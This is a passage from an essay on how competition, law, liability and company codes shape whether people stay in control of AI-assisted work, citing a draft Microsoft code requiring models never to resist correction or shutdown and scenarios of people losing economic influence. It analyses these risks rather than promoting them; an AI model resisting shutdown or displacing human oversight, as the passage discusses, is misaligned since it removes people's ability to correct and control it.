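Even a modest advantage could be decisive. If a firm grew 10% faster each year because it had stopped waiting for human approval, it would be 2.6 times as large as an initially equal rival after ten years. Keeping the approvals would leave the firm better off on average only if dropping them created at least a 9% chance each year of destroying it. A firm also has little commercial reason to count the harm its mistakes do to other people, unless the law makes it pay.

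The argument depends on AI making decisions at least nearly as well as people do. Where AI does worse than that, the careful firm should win. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair for the most extreme outcome, in which people lose influence over the whole economy, but a halt in progress wouldn't give the software company's reviewers more time for each change. AI in early 2026 was already good enough for the company to move much of the reviewing away from people, and no competitor had forced the company to do so.

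### Law, liability and deliberate choice

Governments can require every firm to keep a human decision-maker, so that no domestic competitor gains by removing theirs. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). This gives clinicians the power to refuse an output, but it doesn't guarantee them time to check it. A doctor who has to approve 300 results in an hour has 12 seconds for each. A rule meant to keep doctors in charge would also have to limit how many results they could approve in an hour.

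Liability rules could strengthen or weaken human control. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold a person further up the chain of command responsible for what a minotaur does. If a firm has to pay for the damage whether or not somebody signed off, it has a good reason to employ reviewers who catch mistakes, which would help keep people useful and in charge. If the signature moves the blame to the reviewer, the firm benefits from employing one even if they have no time to read anything, which would create jobs like the freelance writer's.

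AI companies can also choose to preserve human control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, communicate in ways people can understand, and treat any breach of the code as a failure (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code to train its models after six weeks of public comment.

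If the training works, the code will help with two of the conditions, because people will be able to stop the AI and will have a better chance of understanding it. But the code doesn't govern how employers organise work. A firm could use a perfectly obedient model to send a warehouse worker a new order through an earpiece every ten seconds. The manager, not the worker, would control the model.

Who counts as in charge therefore depends partly on who is counted as part of the team. Sparrow and Henschke note that a squad taking orders from an AI is a minotaur, but a human officer may command the AI, so the larger unit could still be a centaur. The software company could also be a centaur, because its managers chose to automate reviews. People at the top of an organisation could stay in charge while nearly everyone below them lost control, but this would leave very few operators.

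Some people may want to keep humans making decisions even where AI would do better. Sparrow and Henschke discuss the objections that a machine can't respect people as ends in themselves, and that obeying one means submitting to arbitrary power. They reply that soldiers already accept much the same from human commanders, but both writers still sense something wrong in letting a machine send people to their deaths. A society could reasonably accept slower or less accurate decisions for such reasons. People would then stay in charge because the society valued human control, so how long they kept their jobs wouldn't show that they improved the results.

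### Are people with preferences part of the team?

If AI does all the work and makes all the technical decisions but still has to ask people what they want, those people could be producers or customers. Someone who tells an architect that they like big windows is a customer, even though the architect needs to know this to design the right house. A film director who cuts a scene that audiences would find dull is a producer, because that judgement makes the film better for other people.

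A reasonable test of whether someone is part of the producing team is whether their contribution would give someone else a better result. An editor with good taste passes, as does a product manager who understands customers. Someone who only describes their own wishes doesn't, unless those wishes are useful evidence of what many others want. AI can compete with the editor by learning to predict readers' tastes, but even an AI that predicted a customer's wishes perfectly would still be serving that customer. If customers counted as part of the team, the cyborg period would last as long as people wanted anything, and we couldn't learn anything from its length about what people can do.

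Customers can still be in charge of what an economy produces without understanding how its factories work. They only need to understand what they are being offered, and they can refuse to buy if another seller has something better. But they also need money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that consumers can spend mainly because they earn. If AI replaced most of their work, their influence would depend on what they owned and what governments paid them. Voters could demand a share of the income from AI, but Kulveit and colleagues think governments would have less reason to listen once their tax revenue came from AI profits instead of people's work.
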